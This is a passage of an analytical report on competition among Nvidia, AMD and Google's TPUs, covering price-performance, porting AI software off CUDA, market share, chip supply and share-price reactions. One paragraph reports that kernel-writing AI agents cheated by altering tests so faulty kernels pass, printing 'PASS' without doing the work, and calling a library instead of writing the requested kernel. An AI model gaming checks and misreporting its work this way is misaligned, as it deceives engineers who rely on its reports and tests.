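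The hourly price is only half of the comparison. Suppose a chip costs $p$ an hour, has a peak speed of $F$, and reaches a fraction $u$ of that speed in practice. The TPU is cheaper for the same work if

$$\frac{u_{\text{TPU}}}{u_{\text{GPU}}} > \frac{p_{\text{TPU}}}{p_{\text{GPU}}} \times \frac{F_{\text{GPU}}}{F_{\text{TPU}}}.$$

With SemiAnalysis's price ratio of 0.59 and the two chips' approximate peak speeds, the result depends very much on what kind of work the customer has:

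| What limits the speed | Ironwood | GB300 | Ironwood is cheaper if it reaches at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic with eight-bit numbers | 4.6 quadrillion operations a second | 5 quadrillion | 64% of the GB300's utilization |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second | 64% of the GB300's utilization |
| Arithmetic with four-bit numbers | 4.6 quadrillion (it has to use eight bits) | 15 quadrillion | 192% of the GB300's utilization |

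A company that trains with eight-bit numbers and gets 40% of the GB300's peak speed would need only about 26% of Ironwood's to break even, which leaves a lot of room for imperfect software. If its model works with four-bit arithmetic, though, the GB300 is easily the better value whenever arithmetic is the limit, as it is in processing prompts. The estimate leaves out the cost of adapting software and the GB300's larger memory (288 gigabytes against Ironwood's 192).

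Both companies have since moved on to newer chips. Google says the 8i gives 80% better price-performance in inference than its previous TPU. Nvidia's Vera Rubin is about 1.75 times as fast per GPU as the GB300 in MLPerf's offline test. If Nvidia charged the same for Vera Rubin as for the GB300, the two gains would nearly cancel out, leaving Google about as far ahead as a year ago. But Nvidia probably charges more for Vera Rubin, and Google chose the workload for its own figure. Google also stayed out of the April MLPerf inference round, so buyers have no recent shared test of the two chips. A large customer can learn more by running its own model on rented TPUs for a few weeks than from any published estimate.

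### Buying from a competitor

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all make models that compete with Google's Gemini, so when they rent or buy TPUs, they give a rival some control over how fast they can grow. Pichai said on the July earnings call that Google's "first priority" was allocating what it needed for its own most advanced AI. Google still keeps most of its TPUs for itself or its cloud.

A signed contract protects a customer from being cut off outright. Google can't easily take back TPUs that are in Oracle's building or belong to Anthropic's landlords, and it would lose a great deal of money if it drove Anthropic away. Google has less obligation to a customer who wants more chips next year. If TPUs are scarce then, Google will supply Gemini first, and a competitor may have to wait for a generation that Google has already been using for months. Nvidia favors some customers too, but it earns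 its money from chips, so it has much less reason to hold back an AI lab to help a chatbot of its own.

The largest customers protect themselves by using several suppliers. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs as well as on TPUs, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. It has also ordered chips from AMD. Smaller companies can seldom afford to do this, but a retailer or a university has less to fear from Google because it doesn't compete with Gemini.

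Google still relies on Nvidia. Pichai said in July that Google uses "both TPUs and GPUs" to serve its models. This could mean that GPUs are better for some of Google's own work, or that Google can't get enough TPUs. Pichai didn't say which. Either explanation should make a buyer cautious, because even Google, which knows TPUs best, has not found it practical to run everything on them.

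## How hard is it to move AI software off Nvidia chips?

Customers usually come to AMD or Google with software their engineers wrote and tested on Nvidia's GPUs. If it is mostly common open-source code, it may run on an AMD chip the same day, though perhaps slowly. Companies that have written their own low-level code for Nvidia's chips have much more work to do, and those that train large models have the most.

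### From a model to a chip

Developers write models in a framework such as PyTorch or Google's JAX. A single line of PyTorch can multiply two matrices without specifying a chip. To carry out the multiplication, the framework starts a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. Engineers tune kernels to the memory and arithmetic units of one chip, and a well-tuned kernel can be several times as fast as a poorly tuned one.

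For inference, companies also need a serving program, such as vLLM or SGLang, which groups users' requests into batches and tracks their KV caches. Libraries contain ready-made kernels for common operations and for exchanging data between chips. A compiler turns a kernel's source code into instructions the chip can run.

| Layer | Nvidia (CUDA) | AMD (ROCm) | Google (TPU software) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
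| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, and PyTorch with an adapter |
| Serving program | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | vLLM, SGLang, ATOM | vLLM and Google's own programs |
| Mathematics libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | hipBLASLt, MIOpen, AITER | Mostly unnecessary, because the compiler generates the code |
| Exchanging data between chips | NCCL | RCCL, MoRI | Part of the compiler |
| Compiler | Nvidia's CUDA compiler | AMD's HIP compiler | XLA |
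| Languages for new kernels | CUDA C++, Triton | HIP, Triton, FlyDSL | Pallas |

(The frameworks, vLLM and SGLang are independent of CUDA and ROCm but have versions for each.)

CUDA's compiler, driver library and mathematics libraries are proprietary, as Stapleton (2026) notes in *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack*. AMD has published the source code of ROCm's compiler and most of its kernels, so outsiders can fix faults themselves.

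AMD designed ROCm to be similar to CUDA. Its programming language, HIP, has a counterpart for most CUDA commands, and a tool can translate many of them automatically. For example, cudaMalloc, which reserves memory, becomes hipMalloc. PyTorch accepts "cuda" as the name for an AMD GPU, so many PyTorch programs run unchanged.

A translated kernel can still give wrong answers. Nvidia's GPUs run threads, which are parallel copies of the same instructions, in groups of 32. AMD's MI355X runs them in groups of 64. Suppose a kernel sums one number from each thread by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Five rounds are enough for 32 numbers, because $2^5 = 32$. On the MI355X, the same five rounds leave out half of the 64 numbers, and the programmer may get no warning.

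Even a correct kernel may be slow because it moves too much data. Suppose a model adds two lists of 16-bit numbers, rescales the sum and converts the result to eight bits. Three separate kernels read and write the equivalent of 6.5 lists, since they pass results to one another through memory. A single "fused" kernel moves the equivalent of 3.5 lists, or 46% less data, because it only reads the two original lists and writes the sum and the half-size eight-bit result.

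Engineers often release a new technique with a kernel written only for Nvidia's latest GPUs, according to Hugging Face's *Creating custom kernels for the AMD MI300*. Owners of other chips then have to wait for a compatible kernel or write their own. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, worked with AMD on fused kernels to run Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, on eight MI300X GPUs.

For a TPU, the XLA compiler processes the whole model and plans in advance how data will move through the chip, so a developer who uses only standard operations may not need to write any kernels. But XLA works best when the size of every matrix is fixed beforehand, and conversations vary in length. A serving program can pad them to a few standard sizes, but padding a 5,000-token prompt to 8,192 tokens wastes 39% of the work. Engineers can avoid much of this waste by writing kernels in Pallas, but they can't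 translate them line by line from CUDA because a TPU's grid works so differently from a GPU's cores.

Moving an ordinary PyTorch model to AMD takes less rewriting than Windows Central's *Can Jensen Huang maintain Nvidia’s grip on AI* suggested in 2025, when it warned that leaving CUDA for TPUs or AMD would mean rewriting "huge amounts of software from scratch". The warning is closer to the truth for a company with hundreds of hand-written CUDA kernels that wants to use TPUs.

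### What each kind of move involves

| | Serving a common open model | Serving a model with custom kernels | Training across thousands of chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What engineers rewrite | Usually nothing, if the serving program supports the model on the new chip | The company's own kernels, and often its code for moving data between chips | Kernels for the forward and backward passes, communication, and the code that saves and restarts a run |
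| What they retest | Accuracy with different prompt lengths and numbers of users | The same, on a private model that nobody else can test | Whether the model still learns as well, over days or weeks |
| What they retune | Batch sizes, number formats, and how the GPUs divide the model | All of that, plus every custom kernel | All of that, plus the network |
| If it goes wrong | Send requests back to Nvidia's GPUs | Send requests back to Nvidia's GPUs | Return to an earlier saved copy and repeat the lost work |

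Inference is usually the easiest to move because it has no backward pass and each group of machines can work independently. If one group fails, the others keep serving requests.

### Open models run early but slowly

When a popular open model comes out, AMD's engineers and the developers of vLLM and SGLang do most of the work of getting it to run on AMD GPUs, so customers don't have to. A customer can often start the model within hours of its release, but reaching a competitive speed takes longer.

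Tuning made DeepSeek V4 a hundred times as fast on AMD's MI355X in 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. SemiAnalysis also reported that Kimi K2.5 became up to 18 times as fast for each user in under 30 days. A customer may therefore have to wait about a month before a new model is worth running on AMD chips.

vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a less extreme case, MiniMax M3 on four MI355X GPUs. With 128 requests in progress, tuning raised output from 297.8 to 623.7 tokens a second per GPU. The typical wait for the first token fell from 3.53 seconds to 1.54. A four-bit version of the model started even slower, at 212.1 tokens a second, although less precise numbers should make a GPU faster. It reached 943.5 after the engineers had improved the software and switched it from four GPUs to two. At the same price per GPU-hour, that cuts the cost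 of a token by more than three-quarters, a much bigger effect than the 30% lead AMD claims for its newest chip.

Almost any part of the software can be the bottleneck. For the Kimi models, AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* (2026) lists the attention kernels (which relate each token to earlier ones), the expert kernels, communication between GPUs at every decode step, and the scheduler that divides time between prefill and decode.

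Speed with short prompts is also a poor guide to speed with long ones. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of real coding agents, some hundreds of thousands of tokens long. On the day Kimi K3 was released, it worked with short prompts on the MI355X in vLLM, but for the first week it was "completely unusable" on realistic agent work. MiniMax M3 also did badly on AMD with long prompts. Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's engineering managers for rewarding only short-prompt tuning.

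One cause was that, until version 7.14, ROCm lacked a function for batching transfers between the GPU and the computer's ordinary memory. A serving program can move KV caches to ordinary memory and bring them back when a user returns, but without batching, vLLM had to copy many small pieces one after another. None of AMD's best results for MiniMax M3 used ordinary memory in this way, while Nvidia's did whenever more than 20 sessions ran at once.

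The results for another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, distinguish fairly clearly between the effects of software and hardware. In SGLang, at a fast 150 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's cost advantage was so large that AMD would have been more expensive even if it had given its GPUs away. With AMD's own serving program, ATOM, AMD delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 rack over part of the range, when the measure included the wait for the first token. So AMD's hardware can run the model economically, but Quilici and colleagues found that most AI labs don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks too many features. They urged AMD to move ATOM's improvements into vLLM and SGLang.

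AMD also has to keep up as Nvidia improves. AMD says that its GPUs led on MiniMax M3 within days of the model's launch and that Nvidia then caught up. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar until 21 August, when improvements to vLLM put Nvidia ahead.

#### Fast but wrong

Some of AMD's software faults affected the accuracy of answers as well as speed. Before March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, when operators used separate GPUs for prefill and decode and divided the attention work in a certain way. It scored above 95% when the attention work wasn't divided that way. AMD fixed that fault, but SemiAnalysis found another in a different setup. The model scored about 80% with exactly 64 requests in progress and about 94% at every other level tested. AMD attributed this to rounding problems in certain kernels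 and, as of July, had declined to prioritize a fix.

A customer who tested with 32 or 128 users would have missed the fault. Retesting therefore has to cover each combination of model, number format and load that the customer will use, which takes time even when nobody has to rewrite anything.

The difficulty of moving AI software off Nvidia chips depends largely on automated tests that block a change to vLLM if it breaks something. AMD aimed to have at least 90% as many of these tests as CUDA by AMD's July conference. It missed the target after managers took computers away from the team responsible, SemiAnalysis reported. Until AMD catches up, an update to vLLM is more likely to break a working service on AMD chips than on Nvidia's.

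### Did AI overcome CUDA in three days?

Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, reportedly wrote in a note that AI overcame the protection CUDA gives Nvidia in three days. Anthropic gave investors the same figure before its stock market listing. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said the company's Mythos model had got Claude running on AMD chips in three days "with basically no human intervention".

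*Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (International Business Times, 2026) describes much narrower work than its title suggests. Claude Mythos Preview got prompt processing for one Anthropic model to a useful speed on AMD's MI355X GPUs, writing or adapting nearly all the kernels. Such work previously took up to 12 months, according to *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026).

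The three days covered only prompt processing for one model. They did not cover training, Anthropic's other models, or decode, which is usually harder to make fast. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill went to serving customers, and most went to research and development, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Prompt processing for one model accounts for only a fraction of the spending on serving customers.

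A "useful" speed may also be far below the best possible speed. MiniMax M3 was arguably useful on the MI355X before vLLM's engineers doubled its output.

Anthropic had advantages that most companies lack. It already ran Claude on three other makes of chip, so its engineers had practice in moving the software and presumably had good tests of whether a new version gave the right answers. It also had an incentive to tell this story, because it was selling its own shares, its main product writes code, and AMD had promised to invest in it.

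The result is still impressive. Processing prompts on AMD chips is valuable even if a different chip generates the answers. Even if the actual gain was a tenth of the one in the comparison, Mythos reduced a year of work to about a month.

Anthropic probably did this work months before Huang's troubles. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Brown had used Claude over a weekend to get Anthropic's inference software running on AMD chips, which sounds like the same project. AMD said that month that Anthropic was already using its MI355X GPUs. International Business Times published its report on 12 November, the day Huang resigned, so some customers may have heard both pieces of news on the same day.

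#### The work for Helios

Anthropic's large order is for the MI455X in Helios, which has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's GPUs do. Engineers who tuned kernels for groups of 64 have to revise them. Nvidia's Rubin is much closer to its predecessor, so customers who stay with Nvidia have less to redo.

In mid-July, AMD added basic support for the MI455X to its version of PyTorch, but without automated tests on the chip, and important kernels were still missing. SemiAnalysis found that none of the public software for Helios could yet spread a model's experts across many GPUs, although doing so is one of the main reasons to buy a rack-scale system. AMD must have made progress by October, when it ran DeepSeek-R1 on Helios in its own laboratory.

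### Can AI agents do the rest?

Other engineers have had similar, if less dramatic, success with AI. SemiAnalysis uses agents to download the instructions for a new model, run it on AMD's GPUs, read the error messages and propose fixes, with some guidance from people. It said a team of two and a half engineers couldn't have done this three to six months earlier.

AMD has built an agent that writes and tunes kernels. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes the latest version, which can plan its work, find the relevant tests and change several files at once. In one case on the MI355X, an agent's rewrite made a whole model about 21.8% faster. On the kernels for a model's experts, the agent couldn't get past about 1.1 times the original speed. So these agents can find worthwhile improvements, but a customer can't count on a large one every time.

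The agents also cheat. They have changed tests to make wrong kernels pass, printed "PASS" without doing the work, and called a ready-made library when the task was to write a faster kernel. AMD's engineers had to block these tricks one by one, so people still need to write trustworthy tests, which may become the most expensive part of a move.

AI agents need GPUs to test their code on, and AMD doesn't have enough for its developers. It planned to add about 8,000 in the second half of 2026, but SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia's developers would still have more than ten times as much stable capacity. Agents make it easier to leave CUDA, but they also help Nvidia's engineers stay ahead in speed.

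Bob O'Donnell, president of the research firm TECHnalysis, argued in July that AI translation and Triton, OpenAI's language for writing kernels for several makes of chip, were making CUDA less of a barrier. Sarbjeet Johal of Stackpane answered that AMD could not match in one or two years the libraries Nvidia had built over 18. "Developers live and die by the libraries", he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI hardware competition heats up at AMD Advancing AI* (2026). Johal is probably right about unusual scientific and industrial software, which depends on many specialized libraries, but a company that only runs language models needs far fewer.

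AI agents that help move software could matter most to medium-sized customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving to AMD costs $4 million in engineering and saves 10% of a company's computing bill. The company would have to spend $40 million a year on computing to recover the cost within a year. If agents cut the engineering cost to $400,000, it would only have to spend $4 million a year. Anthropic and Meta would have found the move worthwhile even at the higher engineering cost.

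### Training is harder to move

A training run puts much more computing at risk than a batch of answers. On 10,000 GPUs at an illustrative $4 an hour each, a faulty kernel that makes the model learn slightly worse can waste up to $13 million of computing if nobody notices for two weeks. Hardware failures are also frequent at that scale. If each GPU fails once in five years on average, one of the 10,000 fails every four or five hours, and the software has to resume the run quickly each time.

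The move can also require a lot of new code. AMD adapted its training software, Primus, to train DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the MI355X. The model has 284 billion parameters, three types of attention and 256 experts. AMD's engineers found that each of the model's unusual features broke an assumption in the standard version of Megatron-LM, a training library that Nvidia created. Some of this work would have been necessary on Nvidia's GPUs too.

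Gioino reports that Joe Kaiser, the investor who worried about Nvidia's guarantees, expects Nvidia to continue to dominate AI training for at least two or three years because customers have built their software on CUDA. He and Anthropic could both be right, since Mythos moved only part of the inference for one model.

Kaiser's forecast is less convincing for the largest AI developers. Google trained Gemini 3 on TPUs, and Cohere trains models on AMD's GPUs in Oracle's cloud, so training without Nvidia is already possible. Two or three years seems reasonable for a company with years of CUDA training code and only a few engineers who understand it. Such a company can move its inference first and keep training on Nvidia until it next redesigns its model, when it would have to rewrite much of the code anyway.

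## How much business has moved, and how much could?

By revenue, Nvidia has not yet lost any ground to AMD. Its data center business took in $107.6 billion in the latest quarter and AMD's took in $8.5 billion, so Nvidia had 92.7% of the combined total. A year earlier it had 92.2%. (These figures include AMD's server processors and Nvidia's networking equipment, and the companies' quarters end about a month apart.)

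Google doesn't fit this comparison because it uses most of its TPUs itself or rents them out through its cloud. Analysts disagree on how to count those chips, which is probably the main reason estimates of Nvidia's market share range from about 60% to 85%.

### Why the market-share estimates differ

On the day Huang resigned, *Jensen Huang and the future of the AI boom* (Azhar, 2026) put Nvidia's share of the market at 85%. The next day, Hindustan Times put its share of computing power at about three-fifths. Azhar's figure links to a September 2025 market outlook by the research firm IDC, so it was already more than a year old, and it most likely covers chips that one company sells to another. The lower figure presumably includes chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, because Hindustan Times counts both companies among Nvidia's rivals.

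Both estimates could be right. Suppose Nvidia sells chips with 60 units of computing power, AMD and other chipmakers sell 10, and Google and Amazon build 30 for their own data centers. Nvidia's share then depends on what the analyst counts:

| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Nvidia's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All computing power | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| All spending on chips, if Nvidia and AMD charge twice as much per unit as Google and Amazon pay for their own | 120 of 170 | 71% |
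| Only chips sold to other companies | 60 of 70 | 86% |

Now suppose that all 30 units in this example are Google's, leaving out Amazon's chips for simplicity, and that Google sells a third of them to Anthropic. Nvidia's share of chips sold to others drops from 86% to 75%, although it sells as many as before. Its share of all computing power stays at 60%. Google's decision to sell TPUs may therefore account for some of the share Nvidia appears to lose to Google in the next few years, even if no customer leaves Nvidia.

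Chip counts are also hard to interpret. Azhar writes that Nvidia sold nearly 14 million flagship AI chips in the five years to 2026, and links to a chart by the research group Epoch AI that uses "H100 equivalents". A GPU three times as fast as the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, counts as three, so the 14 million figure probably measures computing power, not the number of physical chips.

### How Nvidia can lose share and still grow

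If Nvidia has 80% of a market worth 100, it sells 80. If the market grows to 150 and Nvidia's share falls to 70%, it sells 105. Its sales have risen by 31% and its competitors' have more than doubled, from 20 to 45, so both sides can truthfully tell investors that they are winning.

When a market grows by a factor $g$, a company with an initial share $s$ sells less than before only if its new share falls below

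$$\frac{s}{g}.$$

If Nvidia had 80% of a market that grew by half, its share could fall by a third, to about 53% (80% divided by 1.5), before its sales began to shrink.

The companies' own forecasts imply a much smaller change. Nvidia forecasts 75% growth for the next fiscal year. If its latest quarterly data center sales grew by that much and AMD's exactly doubled, Nvidia's share of their combined revenue would fall from 92.7% to 91.7%. Nvidia would take in $81 billion more a quarter and AMD $8.5 billion more.

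### From the wafer to the data center

AMD could grow faster if it could make more chips, but each stage of production has its own limit. TSMC prints chips on round silicon wafers 300 millimeters across. For a wafer of diameter $d$ and chips of area $S$, a common estimate of the number of whole chips is

$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}.$$

The second term subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. A chip of 800 square millimeters, close to the largest that the machines can print in one piece, fits about 64 times. If 80% of those work and each GPU needs two, a wafer yields about 25 GPUs, and a rack with 72 GPUs uses up nearly three wafers. The illustrative gigawatt of 288,000 GPUs would take about 11,500. (AMD builds its GPUs from smaller pieces, which wastes less of the wafer but makes assembly more complicated.)

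In the next step, packaging, TSMC or a contractor mounts the finished chips and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring. Packaging needs different equipment from wafer production, so a company with plenty of wafers may still have to wait for a packaging line. Mistakes are expensive because one bad connection can ruin working chips and memory.

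Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. A shortage hurts AMD more than Nvidia, because AMD's best argument for the MI455X is its 432 gigabytes of memory. The memory in 100,000 MI455Xs would equip 150,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. AMD's new MI450X has only 288 gigabytes, so it would help if memory ran short, and that may be one reason AMD introduced it.

Finally, server makers have to build the racks, and the customer needs a building with enough electricity and cooling. A buyer who has already reserved power for 2027 may accept whichever make of chip arrives on time.

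#### What Nvidia has reserved

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, secwatch.observer reports. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter implies production costs of about $37 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover roughly two and a half years of production, or less if sales grow as Nvidia expects.

AMD could hardly make commitments on this scale. Its revenue last quarter was $13.4 billion, so $390 billion is more than seven years of sales at that rate. When Nvidia's commitments were near $100 billion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang whether locking up scarce components was the company's real protection against competitors. Huang called it one of the things Nvidia can do that are "hard for someone else to do".

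The commitments are also a risk for Nvidia. If demand fell, it would still have to pay for much of this capacity, while a competitor that had reserved less could cut back more easily.

Reports that Nvidia and AMD had sold all their 2026 output came from Nvidia's management in 2025 and from Morgan in July. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, since a shortage encourages customers to order early. But it later raised its supply commitments by 40% in three months, which it would have had little reason to do if it had unsold GPUs.

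### When a gain for AMD is not a loss for Nvidia

Suppose Nvidia can make 100 racks a month and customers want 130. If customers buy 20 of those from AMD instead, Nvidia still sells 100 and fewer orders go unfilled. Nvidia loses sales only if orders for more than 30 racks move elsewhere. AMD's customers may well include some who would have preferred Nvidia but couldn't get a delivery date.

Nvidia can still lose out before that point. A customer with an offer from AMD can bargain harder with Nvidia, and one that has adapted its software to AMD's chips can order more of them. The two companies also compete for TSMC's capacity, so an extra wafer for AMD may be one that Nvidia wanted.

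AMD's planned supply limits how much business it can take soon. It expects to supply roughly 3 gigawatts of equipment in 2027, which would be worth $63 billion at the illustrative $21 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's last two quarters and its forecast for the current one add up to $342 billion. Growth of 75% on those three quarters alone, leaving out the first quarter of its fiscal year, would bring next year's revenue to about $600 billion. AMD's planned supply of AI systems would then be worth about a tenth of Nvidia's sales.

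Much of that supply already had a buyer before Huang resigned, so a neocloud that ordered from AMD on 13 November might have had to wait until 2028 unless another customer gave up its place.

### What investors expected

Share prices react faster than orders do. If investors thought Huang's exit would send customers to AMD and Google, Nvidia's shares should have fallen on 12 November, and AMD's and Alphabet's should have risen.

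| | 12 November, during trading | 12 November, close | 23 November, close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Down as much as 14% | −4.3% | +31.5% |
| AMD | — | +5.9% | +6.9% |
| Alphabet | — | Higher | +6.3% |
| CoreWeave | Down 16.8%, then about 6% | — | +22.3% |
| S&P 500 index | — | −0.4% | +4.7% |

Nvidia's shares opened sharply lower after Huang's resignation but recovered most of the loss, and AMD rose as investors looked for companies that might benefit, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, gained 5.5%. The Austrian news agency APA's *Nvidia-Aktie fällt um 4 % nach Rücktritt von Huang* (2026) also lists Alphabet among the day's gainers.

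Treating an early intraday price as the closing price would have greatly overstated CoreWeave's loss. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Trading Snapshot Shows 16.8% Stock Loss at $50.75* (2026) recorded the price about twenty minutes after the market opened. By 11:20 that morning, the shares had recovered to $57.44, about 6% below the previous day's close (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

Nvidia lost about $180 billion in market value by the close that day, while AMD gained about $54 billion. The Nvidia figure assumes about 24 billion shares, an estimate based on its profit and earnings per share. A shift of customers could explain part of Nvidia's loss, but investors had other reasons to sell, such as the investigations and the threat of stricter export rules.

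AMD's shares rose 6% on 12 November, then fell 8.4% the next day, to about 3% below their level before the resignation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to doubts about AI spending, because server makers and other hardware companies fell too. If AMD's shares can fall that much without any news about AMD, the 6% rise is weak evidence that customers were about to switch.

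#### The return as a second test

AMD's shares rose almost 7% when Huang was reinstated on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). They should have fallen if AMD had been benefiting from his absence.

Economists usually subtract the movement of the whole market from that of a single share:

$$\text{unexplained change} = \text{change in the share} - \beta \times \text{change in the market},$$

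where $\beta$ is how strongly the share normally follows the market. Assume, for illustration, a value of 2 for AMD. Its unexplained change was then a gain of 6.6% when Huang left and a loss of 2.6% when he came back. By this measure, investors did think that AMD had lost a little of its opportunity.

The method has a weakness here, because the news about Huang moved the market itself. The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies rose 14% that day. AMD did worse than the index but still gained a lot. Investors seem to have expected Huang's return to keep money flowing into AI, and to have thought this would help AMD more than tougher competition from Nvidia would hurt it. CoreWeave's 22% jump fits this explanation, since neoclouds depend heavily on Nvidia's backing.

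Huang's return was only part of the reason for the rally, though. Stock futures were already up before Nvidia announced it, according to Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026), and Oracle said the same day that it had all the funding it needed for its deal with OpenAI.

#### The wider fall in AI shares

Nvidia's shares had been falling since early October, before the first reports about Huang. They lost 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, while the Nasdaq Composite index lost 17.9%, according to a chart in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). The closing loss on the day Huang resigned was a small part of Nvidia's total decline.

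*Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026), published the day before Huang resigned, blamed the fall in Nvidia's shares on the board's investigation, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and high inflation. Investors also worried about the heavy borrowing behind AI projects and about regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Nvidia's shares fell another 23% in the week of 16 November, despite record results. The board refused to take Huang back that week, but the whole market was also falling.

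The relief did not last long either. Nvidia's shares were still down 26% for the month on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). On 4 December, eleven days after Huang returned to lead Nvidia following an eleven-day absence, CoreWeave fell 12.2% in another broad decline, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026).

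### Nvidia's results and orders since the resignation

Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, up 20% from the previous quarter, and its operating profit was $77.5 billion. According to *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026), Vera Rubin alone brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments, more than twice the revenue of AMD's whole data center business.

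Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, 12% more than in the last one, but this quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Revenue per week would rise by only 4%, from $8.9 billion to about $9.3 billion. That is still growth from a record level, and Nvidia may have been cautious with an interim chief executive in charge. But the extra week makes Nvidia's growth look closer to AMD's forecast of 27% than it is.

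The results also include a possible sign of competition. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71%, from about $35 billion a year earlier (calculated from its published growth rates) to $60.1 billion, while sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses grew by 195%. Hyperscalers are the customers that have their own chips and buy large amounts from AMD, so they may be giving Nvidia a smaller share of their spending. Neoclouds may also have grown faster simply because they started from a lower level and had Nvidia's financial help.

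#### Orders that customers cannot cancel

The fast-growing group is also the one most likely to run out of money. Kress told investors that next year's growth depends partly on customers' access to capital. She also said that Nvidia's guarantee for a neocloud takes effect only once the neocloud has secured financing, Patience reports. A neocloud therefore can't count on a guarantee if no lender will finance it.

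Nscale, a British neocloud, shows what can go wrong. It placed an order for Nvidia chips that it can't cancel, for a $45 billion contract with Anthropic in West Virginia, but has no binding financing for the site. It owed $5.5 billion by the end of September, compared with only $137 million three months earlier. In the first nine months of the year, it lost about $1.7 billion on revenue of $307 million. Nvidia has doubled the financing it has committed to Nscale, to $2 billion.

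Nscale could not have moved this order to AMD even if Huang's exit had worried it. Noncancelable orders protect Nvidia when customers suddenly change their minds, but not when they can't pay. Nvidia also wrote down its investments in private companies by $1.8 billion last quarter. For now, customers' inability to pay seems a more immediate threat to its sales than a shift to AMD.

#### Halted shipments in Southeast Asia

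The largest reported disruption to Nvidia's orders since 12 November concerns exports to Southeast Asia. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries there. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in the region that they can't deliver servers already on order. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays these reports and uses public trade statistics to estimate the value of the affected exports at $11 billion or more in 2026. That is about a tenth of Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue.

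Pressure over chips that end up in China caused the halt, and the buyers still wanted the servers. AMD probably can't replace many of them, because the new U.S. export rule isn't limited to Nvidia's chips. AMD might even lose some business, because some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If those chips reach buyers elsewhere, fewer people will need to turn to AMD because Nvidia chips are scarce.

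Huang's resignation may have had an indirect effect here. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) predicted on 12 November that restrictions on China would tighten much faster without him, because he had been their most powerful opponent. The government tightened them with its new rule four days later, but officials rarely write a complicated export rule that quickly, so they had probably begun work on it while Huang was still in charge.

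No buyer has publicly cancelled an Nvidia order because of the resignation. Nvidia's results for the quarter ending in January will be the first to include the eleven days, but will mostly show deliveries of chips that customers ordered months earlier.

### Three forecasts for Nvidia

#### Dylan Patel

Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, took the most dramatic view, writing with his colleagues that "Nvidia doesn't function without Jensen". McNamee, Intagliata and Detrow (2026) interviewed him on the same subject the next day in *Is there an opening for Nvidia's competitors*.

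His argument is mainly about how Nvidia makes decisions. Huang's 60 direct reports let him change the company's direction quickly, and engineers often leave designs open until late so that he can change his mind. But few of the 60 can act without him, and they have had little chance to learn his job. Patel and colleagues considered Ian Buck, who created CUDA, and Jonah Alben, who oversees GPU design, as likely successors. An executive told them that Buck "would rather die than succeed Jensen", and they doubted that either man could manage suppliers as Huang does.

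This account of a real weakness is plausible and draws on people who have worked at Nvidia, but it is less convincing as a forecast about customers. If Nvidia struggled to choose its next design, its chips would be worse in several years, and customers would then have a good reason to leave. Until then, it would be selling products Huang had already approved.

#### Ben Thompson

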